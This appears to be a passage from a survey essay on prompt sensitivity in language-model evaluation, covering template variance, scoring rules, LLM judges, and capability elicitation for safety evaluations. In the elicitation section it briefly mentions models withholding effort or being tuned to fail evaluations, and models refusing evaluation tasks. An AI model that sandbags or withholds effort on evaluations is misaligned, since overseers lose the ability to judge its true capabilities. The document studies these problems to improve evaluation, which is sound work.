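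On LMENTRY's rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B had a maximum of 0.74 and an average of 0.17. The gap of 0.57 gave it a saturation of 0.43 and a combined score of about 0.32. A model with a maximum of 0.60 and an average of 0.55 would have a combined score of 0.57. Falcon is the better choice for the developer of a single application, but the other model is better for almost everyone else. Mizrahi and colleagues similarly found that, across LMENTRY as a whole, models derived from LLaMA matched those derived from T5, an older Google model, on the maximum but tended to fall behind on the average. Many paraphrases reduced the LLaMA-derived models' accuracy to almost zero.

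The maximum can overstate a model's performance, because the highest of 200 noisy scores is high partly by chance. Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to confirm the chosen template on new samples. In the DOVE data, picking the complete prompt with the highest score so far became reliable only after tens of millions of evaluations. With less data, choosing the best label style, separator and phrasing separately worked better.

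An average or a box plot requires a decision about how many templates to run. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, turned this into a statistical question. They treat a model's score as a random variable that depends on which prompt variant the evaluator happens to draw, and they want its mean and its variance over all variants that preserve the meaning. A sample of *n* variants counts as reliable if, for both quantities,

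**P( |value in the sample − true value| > ε ) < δ**

They suggest ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, meaning an error of no more than 0.01 with a probability of at least 90%. The true values are unknown, so an evaluator first runs a reference model that takes little compute on a large set of variants, 100 in their experiments, and treats the results as the true values. The evaluator then finds the smallest *n* for which random subsets of *n* variants meet this target, and runs every model on *n* variants. In their tests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a safe upper estimate of the number that the much larger Llama-3.3-70B needed.

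If scores have a standard deviation of 4 points across templates, as LLaMA-2-7B's did on the median task, and are roughly normally distributed, a single template's score will differ from the mean by more than 1 point about 80% of the time. Estimating the mean to within 1 point with 90% probability takes about (1.645 × 4)² ≈ 43 templates.

Lior and colleagues applied their procedure to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok-3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU, GPQA-Diamond and SimpleQA. These results matter because the models were leading ones in early 2025, while earlier studies relied mostly on small open models. Every model's score varied with the prompt, and the box plots often overlapped too much to show a clear winner. An evaluator who favored one model could often have found a reasonable-looking prompt that ranked it first.

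The obvious objection to testing many templates is cost. Forty-three runs cost 43 times as much as one, and reasoning models already produce tens of thousands of tokens for a single hard question. An evaluator who needs only the average score can avoid most of this expense. When Mizrahi and colleagues tested the OpenAI models, they drew a random paraphrase for each query instead of running every paraphrase on every query. One such pass costs no more than an ordinary evaluation, and its expected score is exactly the average over templates. They repeated it 20 times to get a steadier estimate. The paraphrases also need little checking, since leaving the faulty ones in had almost no effect on the ranking of models under any of the study's measures. Random draws don't identify the best and worst templates, so an evaluator who wants those still needs a search such as FormatSpread's.

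A more fundamental difficulty is deciding which templates to average. Lior and colleagues give every variant equal weight, so a layout with tabs and lower-case Roman numerals counts as much as the one most people would write, and the average can be a score that few users would see. Adding or removing a family of odd formats changes the average without any change in the model. Using a single template doesn't solve this, because it gives that template all the weight and the rest none, usually without a reason. With an average over a published list, readers can at least see the weights and disagree with them. Ulurmak and Kurban ask for about this much disclosure as a minimum: the exact template, the generation settings, the policy on option order, the number of prompt variants and the rule for combining their scores. If a ranking reverses under reasonable changes, they want authors to report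 the reversal instead of a single order.

### When one format is enough

Sclar and colleagues think only some evaluations need many formats. They consider it valid for someone building a system on top of a language model to pick one format that works well enough and keep it. The system will use that format every time, so its accuracy under other formats doesn't affect how well it works. The same developer does need more formats when comparing the finished system with an unmodified model. The developer will probably have tried several prompts for the system and only one for the unmodified model, and some of the apparent improvement may come from that difference in effort. Sclar and colleagues also ask for a range of formats when a model will do socially sensitive work, such as classifying stereotypes, because ordinary users may happen to use formats that work badly. They ask for the same when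 researchers claim that a model has a general ability such as theory of mind, the capacity to work out what other people believe.

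## The view that scoring rules create most of the variation

Log-likelihood scoring and strict matching, the two rules behind the spreads that Sclar and colleagues measured, can both give a low score to a model that can answer correctly. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that such scoring errors cause most of the reported prompt sensitivity. They say a model usually gives the same answer under different templates but words it differently, and a rigid scoring rule accepts only some of the wordings, so the template changes the score much more than it changes the answer. If they are right, evaluators could remove most of the problem by scoring more carefully, without running dozens of templates.

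### A correct answer that fails exact matching

Take the half-life question again, with 1/16 as option C. Two of the templates that Hua and colleagues used end with different instructions about the answer's format. Suppose the evaluator's program searches each output for "The answer is" followed by a letter, and the model picks the right option with both templates.

| Instruction in the template | Model's output | Exact matching | LLM judge |
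|---|---|---|---|
| Express your choice as: 'The answer is [choice].' | The answer is C. | Correct | Correct |
| Please respond with 'Option [choice]'. | Option C | Wrong (no match) | Correct |

The model followed its instructions in both cases. If it did this on every question of a benchmark, it would score 100% under one template and 0% under the other, without changing any of its answers.

Real scoring programs usually accept more forms of answer than this one, but the problem is common. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how companies train chat models, warns that scores can drop sharply when the expected form doesn't match the way a model writes. He adds that evaluations without this problem are rare and take a lot of tinkering. Some evaluators work on the prompt instead of the scoring program. Lambert reproduces an MMLU prompt that gives the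 required closing sentence twice, the second time after the word "REMEMBER".

Training data also affects which answer format suits a model. Of two popular collections of mathematics problems, NuminaMath puts the final answer in a LaTeX box, while MetaMath introduces it with the phrase "The answer is:". According to Lambert, strong models can handle several formats but generally work best with one. A scoring program that accepts only one format may therefore favour models trained on more examples of it.

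An LLM judge compares meanings, so it can accept both outputs in the table. The judge in the study received the question, the reference answer and the model's output, and returned "true" or "false" with a short reason. Its instructions were to ignore any explanation in the output and consider only the final answer.

### Twelve templates and two kinds of scoring

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral), and three were smaller commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). GPT-4o paraphrased the original prompts to make 12 templates. The three multiple-choice benchmarks shared one set, which varied the instruction, the option labels and the requested form of the answer. The templates for NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, included a game show and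 a military briefing. The models always generated the most probable next token, so random sampling did not affect the results.

Hua and colleagues measured stability mainly with Spearman's rank correlation. They ranked the models by score under each template, then averaged the correlation over all 66 pairs of templates. The correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The table compares the two kinds of scoring on the same models.

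| Benchmark | Rule-based scoring | Correlation with the rule | Correlation with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | Log-likelihood | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | Log-likelihood | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Log-likelihood | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | Word overlap with the reference | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (competition problems) | Extraction and algebraic comparison | 0.96 | 0.96 |
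| SimpleQA | None available | – | 0.81 |

The multiple-choice rows cover only the four open models, because the others could not be scored by log-likelihood. The paper also gives judge correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 for all seven models on these benchmarks, but high correlations are easier to reach with that set. On ARC-Challenge, for example, every commercial model outscored every open one, so the order of the two groups was clear. The fairer figure for GPQA-Diamond is 0.50, so the ranking of the four open models still depends a good deal on the template.

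Gemma-2's results changed the most. On ARC-Challenge, its accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged across the templates from 0.25, the level expected from guessing, to 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A standard deviation that high within that range means most of the scores were near one end or the other, so some templates seem to have made the measurement fail completely. With the judge, the mean accuracy was 0.90 and the standard deviation was 0.005.

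The paper's text also gives a 0.17 variation in Gemma-2's accuracy under the judge, which conflicts with the paper's tables. If two of twelve scores are 0.17 apart, the standard deviation is at least 0.035, but the tables report a smaller one. The tables are the safer source because they give that smaller figure for two different judges.

Scoring also made a large difference for older models. Hua and colleagues tested two of them to check whether newer models had become more robust than those in the earlier studies. The standard deviation of Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 0.14 under the rule to 0.018 under the judge, while its mean accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.56. For an early Mistral-7B, the standard deviation fell from 0.039 to 0.010.

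### Writing an answer instead of ranking options

The multiple-choice results are the most dramatic, but they don't isolate the effect of the judge, because switching to a judge also changes how the model answers. The model has to write an answer for the judge, whereas it writes nothing under log-likelihood scoring. The log-likelihood rule therefore can't miss a correct answer because of odd wording.

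Letting the model write out its answer may account for much of the improvement. One of the templates tells the model to reply "I have chosen option [choice]". The most probable next token is then "I", so an evaluator who compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D at that position is comparing four unlikely continuations. Two earlier papers studied this first-token scoring. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that the first-token choice often differs from the answer the model goes on to write, and is more sensitive to the prompt format. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found written answers more robust. The two methods were about equally robust only for Mistral, the one model whose first-token choices matched its written answers.

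Hua and colleagues could have separated the effect of having models write out their answers from the effect of using a judge by also marking the same answers with a good pattern-matching program. Without that test, their multiple-choice results are strong evidence against log-likelihood scoring of chat models, but weaker evidence that evaluators need a judge.

NarrativeQA and MATH allow a cleaner comparison, because the model writes an answer under both kinds of scoring. The rule for NarrativeQA measures how many words the output shares with the reference. If the reference is "50 years", the output "Fifty years" gets half marks. Replacing this rule with a judge raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.87. This result supports the argument directly, although only four models had a long enough context window for the test.

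On MATH, the rule extracts the final answer and uses algebra software to check whether it is equivalent to the reference, and using a judge instead made almost no difference. A rule carefully built for its subject can evidently work as well as a judge. Such a rule is easier to build for mathematics, where software can test equivalence, than for questions about a novel.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

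Errors by the judge could have hidden real differences between templates. To check this, Hua and colleagues asked three students to mark answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The students' majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 overall (kappa is agreement corrected for chance, and 1 is perfect). Agreement was lowest on NarrativeQA, at 0.67, but the students agreed with one another only slightly better there.

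The same marks also show how often the template changed whether an answer was correct. The models were either correct under all 12 templates or incorrect under all 12 on 88% of the SimpleQA questions, 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions and 52% of the GPQA-Diamond questions. On MATH, where the templates also changed the solved examples, they did so on 68%. On 24 of the 50 GPQA questions, the answer was correct under some templates and incorrect under others. People marked these answers, so a rigid scoring rule can't be the cause.

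Hua and colleagues take these results as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness. That is reasonable for ARC-Challenge but hard to accept for GPQA. Their measure is admittedly strict, since one differing result out of twelve breaks agreement on a question. But a template that changes many answers can still leave the average almost unchanged if about as many become right as become wrong. Suppose a model knows the answers to 98 of the 198 GPQA questions and guesses the other 100 anew under each template. The standard deviation of its score would be only about 2 points, even though the template affected its answers to half the benchmark.

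Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, designed a measure that doesn't let such changes cancel. For each question, they take every pair of prompts, compute the absolute difference between the two marks, and average over the pairs. They then average over the questions:

**PSS = (1/N) · Σ (mean of |Y(p) − Y(p′)| over all pairs of prompts for question i)**

*Y(p)* is the mark under prompt *p*. If a model answers a question correctly under 11 of 12 prompts, 11 of the 66 pairs of prompts give different marks, and the question contributes 0.17. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, two leading models of 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a PSS of 0.15 and 0.14 respectively across 12 prompts. Two randomly chosen prompts would therefore have led to different results on roughly one problem in seven.

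### When the model breaks the required format

In the worked example, the model followed both templates and the scoring rule was at fault. The rule is harder to blame when a template requires a particular form and the model doesn't produce it. Companies often connect language models to software that expects JSON, a strict format for exchanging data. If that software rejects a correct answer because of its form, the people who depend on it still have to deal with the failure.

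In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) measures compliance separately from accuracy. His parseability score is the share of outputs from which a program can extract a valid answer. His Format Sensitivity Index (FSI) is the spread in accuracy across templates, and his Parseability Sensitivity Index (PSI) is the highest parseability minus the lowest across the same templates.

Mehta tested four models on seven question-answering tasks with five templates. One template asked only for the final answer, and another required a JSON object with a single field. Two asked for labelled lines, with or without markers around them, and the last allowed some reasoning before the answer. He ran 200 questions per task five times each, which produced 140,000 outputs. He padded the prompts with spaces to keep their lengths similar. The table gives averages over the seven tasks.

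| Model | FSI | PSI |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.763 | 0.969 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.024 | 0.003 |

Phi-4's accuracy, averaged over the tasks, was 76 points higher under its best template than under its worst. The JSON template explains much of this gap. It forbade Markdown, but 85% of Phi-4's outputs began with the Markdown symbols that mark a block of code. The program found a valid answer in only 2.8% of the outputs, and accuracy was 0.7%. Qwen's outputs almost always complied, and its accuracy varied by only 2.4 points.

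Mehta also fitted a regression that controls for the model, the task and the template, and found that a 10-point rise in parseability goes with a rise of about 8 points in accuracy. Much of this relationship follows from the scoring. An output that the program can't parse counts as wrong, so accuracy equals parseability multiplied by the accuracy of the parseable outputs. If about 80% of the parseable outputs are correct, the slope will be close to 0.8 whatever causes the parsing failures.

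The experiment itself may have been one such cause. Mehta limited every output to 24 tokens, which is too few for most reasoning, so the limit probably cut off many outputs before the answer when the template allowed reasoning. He also didn't test the settings, now common in commercial APIs, that force a model to produce valid JSON and would prevent most parsing failures in practice.

The results for Gemma-2-9B fit the argument about scoring rules well. With a judge, its accuracy on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of half a point across 12 templates. With Mehta's parsing program, the gap between its best and worst templates averaged 55 points across seven tasks, including ARC-Challenge. The two studies used different templates, so this is not a controlled comparison, but Gemma-2's knowledge of school science is unlikely to have been steady in one study and collapsed in the other.

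Whether a format failure should lower a score depends on what the score is meant to measure. A science benchmark should give a correct answer the same mark whether or not it is inside a code block. But Phi-4 failed to follow an explicit instruction, which matters to a developer who needs clean JSON. Exact matching mixes this failure into the accuracy figure, while a judge told to consider only the final answer leaves it out. Mehta recommends publishing the parseability rate next to the accuracy, which keeps both pieces of information. Dropping the unparseable outputs and reporting accuracy on the rest would be a poor substitute, because a model may comply more often on easy questions.

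### Judges have prompts too

Using a judge adds a second model with its own prompt to the evaluation, but this doesn't necessarily make scores depend more on the template. A judge prompt that is slightly too strict will tend to lower all the scores by similar amounts if the evaluator uses it for every template. Judging causes more trouble when two research groups use different judge prompts, or when the judge's marks depend on the style of answer that a particular template produces. The students' marks are good evidence that this effect of style was small in the study by Hua and colleagues. One of their results does hint at it, though, because the standard deviation of Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores on ARC-Challenge was 0.020 when the same model acted as the judge, but 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini did.

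Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested judges on the same kind of task, comparing an answer with a reference. They used 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark, with answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ten models served as judges, each with three prompts of increasing detail and two levels of reasoning effort. On average, 96.5% of the verdicts were correct. Changing only the prompt's level of detail changed 2.5% of the verdicts and moved accuracy by 0.4 points. On the 47 questions where the judges disagreed most, the same change altered 17.5% of the verdicts.

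The prompt had a larger effect on the type of error. With the shortest prompt, 81% of the judges' errors were wrong answers they accepted, compared with 52% with the longest. Two groups could therefore use equally accurate judges and still publish different scores for the same answers. The accuracy figure is probably somewhat too high, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated the judges' majority verdict as the truth for 553 of the 600 questions, so a mistake made by nearly all the judges counted as correct.

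Judges are less stable when they have no reference answer. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, wrote their study partly as a reply to Hua and colleagues, and asked how much prompt sensitivity remains in the judge. They gave 25 judges 880 items under pairs of equivalent instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", each followed by a request for YES or NO. They also repeated each instruction unchanged, because a judge can disagree with itself on an identical prompt. The difference between the two rates of agreement is the cost of the rewording:

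| Judge's task | Change in agreement from rewording |
|---|---|
| Rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5 | −18.1 points |
| Deciding whether a statement is correct | −5.7 points |
| Choosing the better of two responses | −4.5 points |
| Choosing the more relevant of two passages | −3.4 points |

Several of the judges came from the same companies and may share weaknesses. After allowing for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues could show only for the first two tasks that the effect exceeded 2 points, their threshold for practical importance. No independent person checked that the paired instructions were equivalent, so some of the disagreement could reflect real differences in meaning.

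Smaller studies of judging tasks with no simple right answer suggest the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two equivalent prompts led to different majority verdicts in 5 of 20 cases, though 20 is a very small sample. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) reports that a new prompt moved about 30% of ratings by one point but left overall agreement with human ratings largely the same. As with the models in the GPQA test, the judges' average can stay steady while many individual results change.

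The clearest case of variation from scoring comes from Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which a judge compares one model's responses with another's. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), GPT-4.1 judged the same pairs of responses to 500 requests twice, with the same instructions and no deliberate randomness. The overall score moved by about 1 point, but the result changed on 21.2% of the requests. Instructions that asked for a verdict without reasoning and left out several other directions lowered the overall score by 4.09 points and changed many more results.

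### Rewording requests that have no reference answer

If marking errors explained nearly all prompt sensitivity, rewording a request should hardly change a judge's scores. Zhuo and colleagues tested this with five open models on two benchmarks of open-ended requests. GPT-4 models rewrote each request twice, and another version of GPT-4 judged the responses on a scale from 0 to 1. For comparison, Zhuo and colleagues measured the average difference in quality between responses from Llama 3 8B and the much larger Llama 3 70B.

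On AlpacaEval 2.0, which has simpler requests, the models' PSS was between 0.013 and 0.036, far below the difference of 0.167 between the two Llama models. On Arena-Hard, it was between 0.249 and 0.266, close to the Llama difference of 0.275. If these figures are taken at face value, rewording a difficult request changed response quality almost as much as switching to a model with nearly nine times as many parameters. The effect was largest for tasks such as writing scripts and visualising data, and smallest for those that mainly required knowledge, such as solving IT problems.

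The Arena-Hard figures probably overstate the effect of the wording. PSS adds up absolute differences, so any inconsistency in the judge raises it. Zhuo and colleagues didn't measure how much the judge's marks varied when nothing else changed, and the rerun of GPT-4.1 suggests the marks could vary a lot. Human checkers also found that about one in ten of the rewritten requests they examined no longer meant quite the same as the original. Repeating each original request without changes, and having the judge mark those responses too, would have shown how much of the 0.25 came from the rewording.

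## The view that capability is what the best prompting strategy brings out

An average over templates gives the worst template as much weight as the best. Some researchers object to this because they want to know what a model is able to do, which may differ from how well it does on a typical prompt. They argue that if a model solves a problem with one template and fails with another, it can solve the problem, and the failure only shows that the second template was bad. On this view, a model's capability is its score with the best prompting strategy that anyone could reasonably find.

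On this view, any one score is a lower bound. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, argue that prompt sensitivity and the habit of testing models without tools lead evaluators to underestimate what models can do. They cite a study that raised GPT-4's accuracy on MATH from 53.9% to 84.3% with special prompting and a code interpreter, a tool that runs the programs a model writes. They add that despite years of research, nobody can guarantee that a particular prompt is the best one for a task. An evaluator who had stopped at 53.9% could not have known how much higher the model could score.

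The lower bound holds only under some conditions. A model can get lucky with the questions, so an evaluator has to account for sampling error. Guessing among four options scores about 25%, and a model that saw the answers in training can score well without having the ability being tested. Once the evaluator has dealt with these problems, a right answer is good evidence that a model can do something, while a wrong answer is much weaker evidence that it can't.

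### Phrases that raised a score

The step-by-step prompt of Kojima and colleagues is the best-known case. Besides the GSM8K result, their 2022 paper compares different trigger phrases on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems that take several steps, using the same text-davinci-002 model. Some of them were:

| Phrase placed before the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 17.7% |
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
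| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's think about this logically. | 74.5% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |

With no phrase added, the model looks almost incapable of multi-step arithmetic. Adding the single word "First," raised the score by about 60 points, presumably because the natural continuation is a first step of working. The table also shows how easily a search for phrases can stop too early. Someone who tried "Let's think" would have seen the score more than triple and might well have stopped there, although the best phrase scored 21 points higher.

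A year later, Anthropic described a similar case in *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* (2023). Outside testers had hidden one sentence in a very long document and asked Claude 2.1 a question that the sentence answered, and the model often replied that the document didn't contain enough information. When Anthropic started the model's reply with the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:", the score rose from 27% to 98%. The model could evidently find the sentence all along, and with the original prompt the test had mostly measured its reluctance to rely on a sentence that looked out of place.

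### Ruling out a dangerous capability

Suppose a company has promised not to release any model that can complete more than 20% of the tasks in a test of cyberattack skills. If a model completes 35% with the first prompt the company tries, it is over the limit, since a better prompt could only raise the figure. If it completes 10%, a better prompt might still raise the figure above 20%, so the company has only a lower bound on what the model can do when it needs an upper bound. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that evaluations often aim to estimate an upper bound, and a single untested prompt is a particularly poor way to do that.

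People who use a model after its release also have far more time to experiment than those who tested it. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, notes that many users of a widely deployed model may try many approaches, and it is hard to limit what clever prompting and tools might achieve. Anyone who obtains the model's weights can also retrain it. METR's third reason for active elicitation is that a developer might have adjusted a model to fail the specific tasks in an evaluation while keeping most of the underlying ability. According to *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation techniques, people have brought out hidden capabilities in numerous cases, sometimes long after a model's release.

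Governments have taken up the argument. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) warns that evaluators who skip elicitation may seriously underestimate what skilled or malicious users could do. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. If that is right, a model tested with a plain prompt can look like one from an earlier generation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice for AI requires companies that sign it to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that match the capabilities of potential misusers.

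The newest guidance is more even-handed. *Best Practice* (2026) was published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United Kingdom and the United States. It repeats the warning about underestimates but adds that elicitation can produce overestimates if evaluators fit their prompts too closely to the questions. It also says that elicitation need not always aim for the upper bound. An evaluator who wants to know how a model performs in ordinary use should bring out its abilities to the level an ordinary user would see.

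More prompting may achieve nothing if a model withholds effort.

### The maximum over a class of strategies

In the notation of the first section, let score(*M*, *s*) be the average mark of model *M* under the prompting strategy *s*, with the wrapper and the scoring rule fixed. The capability of *M* relative to a class of strategies *S* is then

**C(M, S) = max score(M, s), over all s in S**

The maximum-performance metric of Mizrahi and colleagues is this quantity with a set of paraphrases as the class. The definition is worthless unless it specifies the class. If any function counted as a strategy, one strategy would add "The correct answer is (C)" to the half-life question and the right letter to every other question. Any model that can copy a letter would then score 100% and count as perfectly capable.

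Forbidding a strategy to look up the reference answer, for instance by allowing only fixed templates, is not enough, because a fixed template could list all 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond with their correct letters. Nobody would write such a template in good faith, but a search program can end up with something close to it. If the program repeatedly tries templates on the same 198 questions and keeps the one with the highest score, it favours templates that give away answers to those questions. Evaluators can keep memorised answers from raising the score by choosing the strategy on one set of questions and scoring it on another.

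Testing a strategy on separate questions doesn't stop it from doing the model's work. A program could recognise half-life questions, calculate (1/2)^(24/6) = 1/16, and write the result into the prompt. It would need no reference answers and would do equally well on new questions, but the score would measure the program rather than the model. A strategy that first puts the question to a stronger model has the same problem. There has to be a limit on how much information about a particular query a strategy contains or computes, but no sharp line separates helpful wording from help with the answer.

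METR treats a model's failure as spurious if the model fails because it lacks a fact that the same piece of text, added to the prompt for every task, would supply. Its examples include the current date and an explanation of how the tools work. If the missing fact or hint is specific to one task, METR counts the failure as real. Under this rule, an evaluator may explain how to use a calculator in every prompt but may not tell the model which equation to use in question 12.

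The rest of METR's procedure applies the same idea to failures of every kind. Evaluators work on a development set of tasks first, read what went wrong, and sort the failures:

- Spurious failures are easy to fix and have little to do with ability. A bug may cut off the instructions, the model may refuse on ethical grounds, or it may submit an answer unchecked with most of its token budget left. Evaluators fix these even when they appear in the final test, or simply count the run as a success.
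- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical concept. Evaluators try to improve on these with the development set, but let them stand in the final test.
- Trade-offs have a fix that would cause trouble elsewhere. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, yet telling it to hurry would hurt on others. Evaluators may treat these as spurious, or try a general fix on the development set and accept whatever failures remain.

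A spurious failure of behaviour should be one that an attentive person without special expertise could spot and correct, and it should recur in the same direction. Evaluators must still use judgement to decide which failures are spurious, and METR acknowledges in its *autonomy evals guide* that the method can overestimate a model's capability if they wrongly label failures as spurious. METR also described its 2024 guidelines as informed guesses because it had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

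The remaining restriction is on how much effort goes into elicitation. Without it, the lower-bound argument can't be answered, because anyone can blame a low score on prompts nobody has tried. METR aims to measure the performance that a moderate amount of elicitation could reach. Evaluators should state that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally another team then tries to do so. If a serious attempt fails, the low score is some evidence that the model lacks the ability, though not proof.

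How much effort is reasonable depends on whom the evaluator is worried about. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious actors differ in their knowledge of a subject, their skill at elicitation and how much computing power they have. A novice who types plain questions can use far fewer strategies than an expert team with its own scaffold. If the team's strategies include all of the novice's, the team's best result can't be worse. One model therefore has several capability figures, and a low figure for novices is weak evidence of what the expert team could do.

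### How a program searches for a prompt

People who tune prompts by hand tend to stop when they like the result. Prompt optimisers search more systematically. Many researchers use DSPy, a programming framework that treats the parts of a prompt as variables to fill in. *A Large-Scale Dataset and Citation Intent Classification in Turkish with LLMs* (2025), which used it to sort academic citations by their purpose, gives the aim as

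**P\* = argmax S(P, D_val), over all prompts P in the search space**

Here *S* is a scoring function such as accuracy, and D_val is a validation set, the questions reserved for comparing prompts. The formula is the same maximum as above, with the search space as the class of strategies.

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, describe how MIPROv2, one of DSPy's optimisers, carries out the search:

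1. It runs the model on training questions and keeps the cases that score well. Each of these questions, together with the model's own output, becomes a candidate few-shot example. If the model had solved the half-life question, its solution could later appear in front of other physics questions.
2. A language model proposes new instructions. It works from a summary of the dataset, the structure of the program, some of the examples, and a record of earlier attempts.
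3. The optimiser combines one instruction with a few examples and scores the resulting prompt on validation questions.
4. From the results so far, it estimates how likely other combinations are to score well, and tries a promising one. This is a Bayesian search, which directs later trials towards the better regions of the search space.
5. After a set number of trials, it returns the combination with the best result.

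The program never changes the model's weights, and it doesn't require a theory of why one prompt works better than another. A simpler DSPy optimiser, Bootstrap Few-Shot with Random Search (BFRS), collects examples in the same way but doesn't change the instruction. It tries random sets of examples and keeps the best set.

### Optimised prompts on the HELM benchmarks

Aali and colleagues added these methods to HELM, a benchmarking framework with public leaderboards that normally gives every model the same prompt. They tested six models on seven benchmarks, three general and four medical. They compared five kinds of prompt: HELM's own, the same instruction in DSPy's layout, the DSPy version with a request for step-by-step reasoning, and the prompts found by BFRS and by MIPROv2. Both optimisers kept the step-by-step request and could include up to three solved examples. The table gives each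 model's average accuracy over the seven benchmarks.

| Model | HELM's prompt | DSPy layout | With step-by-step reasoning | Best of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 65.1% | 69.4% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 61.7% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 59.7% | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| o3 Mini | 70.9% | 73.2% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 59.2% | 64.0% | 64.2% |
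| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 49.3% | 59.0% | 60.4% |

The best prompt raised scores by about 6 points on average, but some models gained more than others, which changed the leaderboard order on five of the seven benchmarks. On MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34.0% to 21.0% with HELM's prompt. With each model's best prompt, that 13-point lead disappeared and Claude scored 35.3% to o3 Mini's 34.7%, a difference far too small to show that Claude is better.

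Claude also overtook o3 Mini on MMLU-Pro, but this reversal is less impressive because the two were less than a point apart at first and about 2 points apart at the end, and each score has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 3 points either way. The clearest change was on GSM8K, where GPT-4o trailed Gemini 2.0 Flash by 81.1% to 84.0% at first and led by 90.7% to 84.2% at the end.

Nearly all of the improvement came from asking for step-by-step reasoning. Averaged over models and benchmarks, accuracy was 60.5% with HELM's prompt, 61.4% in the DSPy layout, 66.2% with step-by-step reasoning, and 66.3% with the optimisers. To check this, Aali and colleagues ran two models on MedCalc-Bench with and without the reasoning request, keeping the instructions and examples the same. Qwen3 4B averaged 21.7% with the request and 8.7% without it. The optimisers' prompts added over 1,700 tokens per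 query, compared with 164 for the plain step-by-step prompt. The most expensive optimiser run cost under $10.

Three methods reached 66%, but they are too similar to show that this is the ceiling for all prompting strategies. Aali and colleagues also tried GEPA, an optimiser in which a language model reflects on the results of earlier prompts and revises them. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o scored 73.2% with GEPA and at most 71.1% with the other methods, though a gap of 2 points on 1,000 questions could be chance. The study also limited outputs to fewer than 200 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning about a hard science question. A higher limit might have raised the scores of the non-reasoning models more than any change of wording.

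### Models that reason without being told to

Five of the six models in the table gained between 4 and 10 points from the step-by-step request. The exception was o3 Mini, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering. Its average fell slightly, from 73.2% to 72.7%, when the request was added to the same layout. It gained a couple of points from switching to the DSPy layout, so its prompt still had some effect.

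Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School similarly found in *Prompting Science Report 2* (2025) that asking reasoning models to think step by step brought little or no improvement in accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, while responses took longer. "Let's think step by step", which more than quadrupled a model's score in 2022, got the model to write out its working. Developers have since trained reasoning models to do this by default, so the phrase is close to redundant for them.

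A low score from a reasoning model may still understate its capability, because much of the remaining improvement available to evaluators comes from changing things other than the prompt's wording. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the limit on how many tokens models could use. Published evaluations on Humanity's Last Exam allow about 64,000 tokens per attempt, and they allowed 5 million. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they raised the limit from about 1 million to 10 million. When the text grew too long for the context window, the scaffold replaced earlier turns with a summary. Models could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt and revise them between submissions.

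Performance rose substantially on several benchmarks, including these two, and newer models generally scored higher than older ones when the budget was large. Testing with a fixed small budget may therefore underestimate a model's ability more with each generation. McFadyen and colleagues present even their own results as a lower bound, since they used simple methods and did not tailor the scaffold to any benchmark. The models in their main experiment were released between May 2025 and March 2026, so their results are much more recent evidence for the lower-bound argument than the examples from 2022 and 2023.

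### A different prompt for every query

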